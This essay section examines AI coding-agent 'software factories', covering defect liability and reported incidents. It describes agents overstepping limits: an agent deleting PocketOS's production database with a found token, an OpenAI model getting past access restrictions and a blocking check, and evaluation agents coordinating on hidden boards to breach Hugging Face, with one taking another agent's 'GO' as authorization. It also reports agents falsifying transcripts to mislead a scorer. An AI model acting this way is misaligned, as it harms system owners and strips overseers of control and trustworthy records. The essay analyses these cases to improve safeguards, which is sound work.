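Outcome tests can replace code reading for finding faults in the scenarios they cover, but not for learning how the system works. How much that loss of understanding matters depends on whether agents can diagnose failures that the team no longer can. Agents can often repair ordinary bugs, but Anthropic's compiler agents needed Carlini's help with the Linux kernel. He changed how they tested the compiler rather than repairing its code himself. A team may therefore not need to know every line if it understands the product's structure and the process that builds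 it.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a team loses the ability to repair code it no longer reads. A team could measure this with a regular drill. Somebody plants a fault in a copy of the product, the engineers look for it without agents, and the team records how long they take. If the time rises from two hours to two days over a year while the product barely grows, the team is losing its understanding of the code, even if every outcome test still passes.

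### Who answers for a defect

Suppose agents in a software factory write and test code that no one at the company reads, and the code lets a dismissed employee keep access to the customer list. Stanford Law School asks whether liability would fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model generated the code, or the company that sold the product. Software liability has traditionally relied on product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties. Stanford Law School argues that none of these was designed for software that no person had examined.

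The customer's claim against the seller may be simpler than this suggests. The seller chose the process, decided when the software was good enough to release and took the customer's money. It would be strange if a company could reduce its responsibility by checking less. It seems harder to settle whether the seller can make the model's developer share the cost, and what counts as a careful factory when a customer has to prove carelessness.

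No such standard exists for outcome tests. If a customer asks how the product was made, a company like StrongDM could truthfully answer that agents wrote it, other agents tested it against imitations of outside services, and the product's satisfaction score was above a threshold. The customer would have no way to judge whether the threshold was high enough.

Stanford Law School notes that contracts for AI-built products still contain almost the same disclaimers as those for software that people wrote and reviewed, so the customer may bear much of the loss. A confident vendor could instead offer a warranty tied to its scores or to the range of scenarios it tests, but Stanford Law School knows of none that does. Insurers have no category for pricing this risk, and investors might see such a warranty as voluntarily taking on liability.

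A factory can make later investigation possible by recording, for each release, who approved the plan, which model and instructions the agents used, which checks ran, and who accepted the remaining risk. These records would not settle who pays for a defect, but without them it may be impossible to trace the defect to any decision.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the system. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit announced that it would separate development databases from production ones. A year later, such accidents were familiar enough that *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) opened with a list of them. Madden blames the tools more than the agents, though he writes on the blog of Prisma, which makes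 database tools.

A better-documented case involves PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates it to 24 April 2026. An agent in the Cursor editor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes. It found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage that held the production database. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the same request deleted the backups stored with it, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

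In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. He writes that nobody had told the agent to delete anything, and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, and Railway had not made it obvious that a narrower one was available. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately.

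PocketOS's founder confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the backups, and said it would make the different levels of access clearer.

Code review could not have prevented the deletion, because the agent never proposed a change to the code. Asking a person to approve the deletion might have worked, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that it often would not. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion without needing anyone's attention at the time. The delay that Railway added causes almost no inconvenience in normal use and greatly reduces the harm when something goes wrong.

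Responsibility is also hard to assign here. The user's computer held a powerful token where an agent could find it, Railway accepted an irreversible request, Cursor built the harness, and Anthropic developed the model. Tom's Hardware said that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and that Railway appeared to accept some of the blame.

### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

A single request deleted the PocketOS database. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how damage can also build up through many steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for another way to proceed, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

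In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to report its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked idea was harmless, but if it had been a trade secret, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

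In another case, a check blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model worked around the check and openly wrote that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to consider what a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as judge each action.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to keep following its instructions during long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. A new monitor follows each run as a whole and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, but OpenAI gives no figures. It then restored limited access and, by 20 July 2026, had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

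OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed in the replay as low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. A factory's operators would learn more from near misses if they rated such events by the harm they could have caused rather than the harm they did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

These safeguards did not cover all of OpenAI's testing. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the following sequence of events.

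| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a service that supplies software packages |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity brings the service down; OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the messages, and resumes its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
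| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed credentials and break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

In the evaluation, ExploitGym, agents must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had no accepted way to report that a task was impossible, and they rarely gave up.

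They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of those seem to have been looking for information about how OpenAI's evaluation scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. The scorer did not check this, so the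 attack could not have raised their scores.

Some agents refused to take part, while others objected and then went along. In OpenAI's account, one agent recognized that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. When another agent posted "GO", the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

OpenAI tested afterwards whether its usual safeguards would have helped. The harness and instructions from its public product reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current monitor for agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the monitoring result is weaker evidence of what an earlier version would have caught.

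The warning in late May did not reach the people who handled the outage in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them and that OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack.

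OpenAI isolated the main model involved and paused some training of the models it intended to release. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning when its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the week of the attack and did not check OpenAI's own report or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigators to also examine the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks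 or months, according to The Decoder.

### What carries over to ordinary factories

The PocketOS incident did not require unusual conditions. Any factory whose agents can find a powerful credential runs the same risk, and every such factory would benefit from narrow permissions and reversible deletions.

The attack on Hugging Face depended much more on its setting. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, removed some of the usual safeguards, asked the agents to break into software, and given them tasks that were sometimes impossible. The main model was not available to the public, and the agents that drove the attack used an exceptional amount of reasoning. The participation of 700 of 1,200 agents is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would do anything similar while repairing a sales report.

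Even an ordinary ticket can be impossible to complete. Symphony's default rules give an agent up to 20 turns while its ticket stays open, which could encourage it to try increasingly strange fixes. A factory should let agents hand such tickets back, as Nora does, and accept a good explanation of why the work cannot be done as a legitimate result. Otherwise, an agent can finish only by producing something that looks like success.

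In factories whose agents coordinate through tickets and shared boards, an agent may also accept any official-sounding message as permission to proceed (a false "GO"). A comment from another agent can be useful, but it should not count as permission. If deleting data requires a person's consent, the merge gate or permission system has to verify that consent itself.

Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, apparently to mislead the scorer. A factory that learns from its logs, or relies on them to establish responsibility, should keep a copy that its agents cannot change.

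A stop button is less useful when damage happens quickly. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted for days, so a 30-minute rule could have limited it if somebody had received the alert. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to react, so only a limit set beforehand or a way to undo the deletion could have protected the data.
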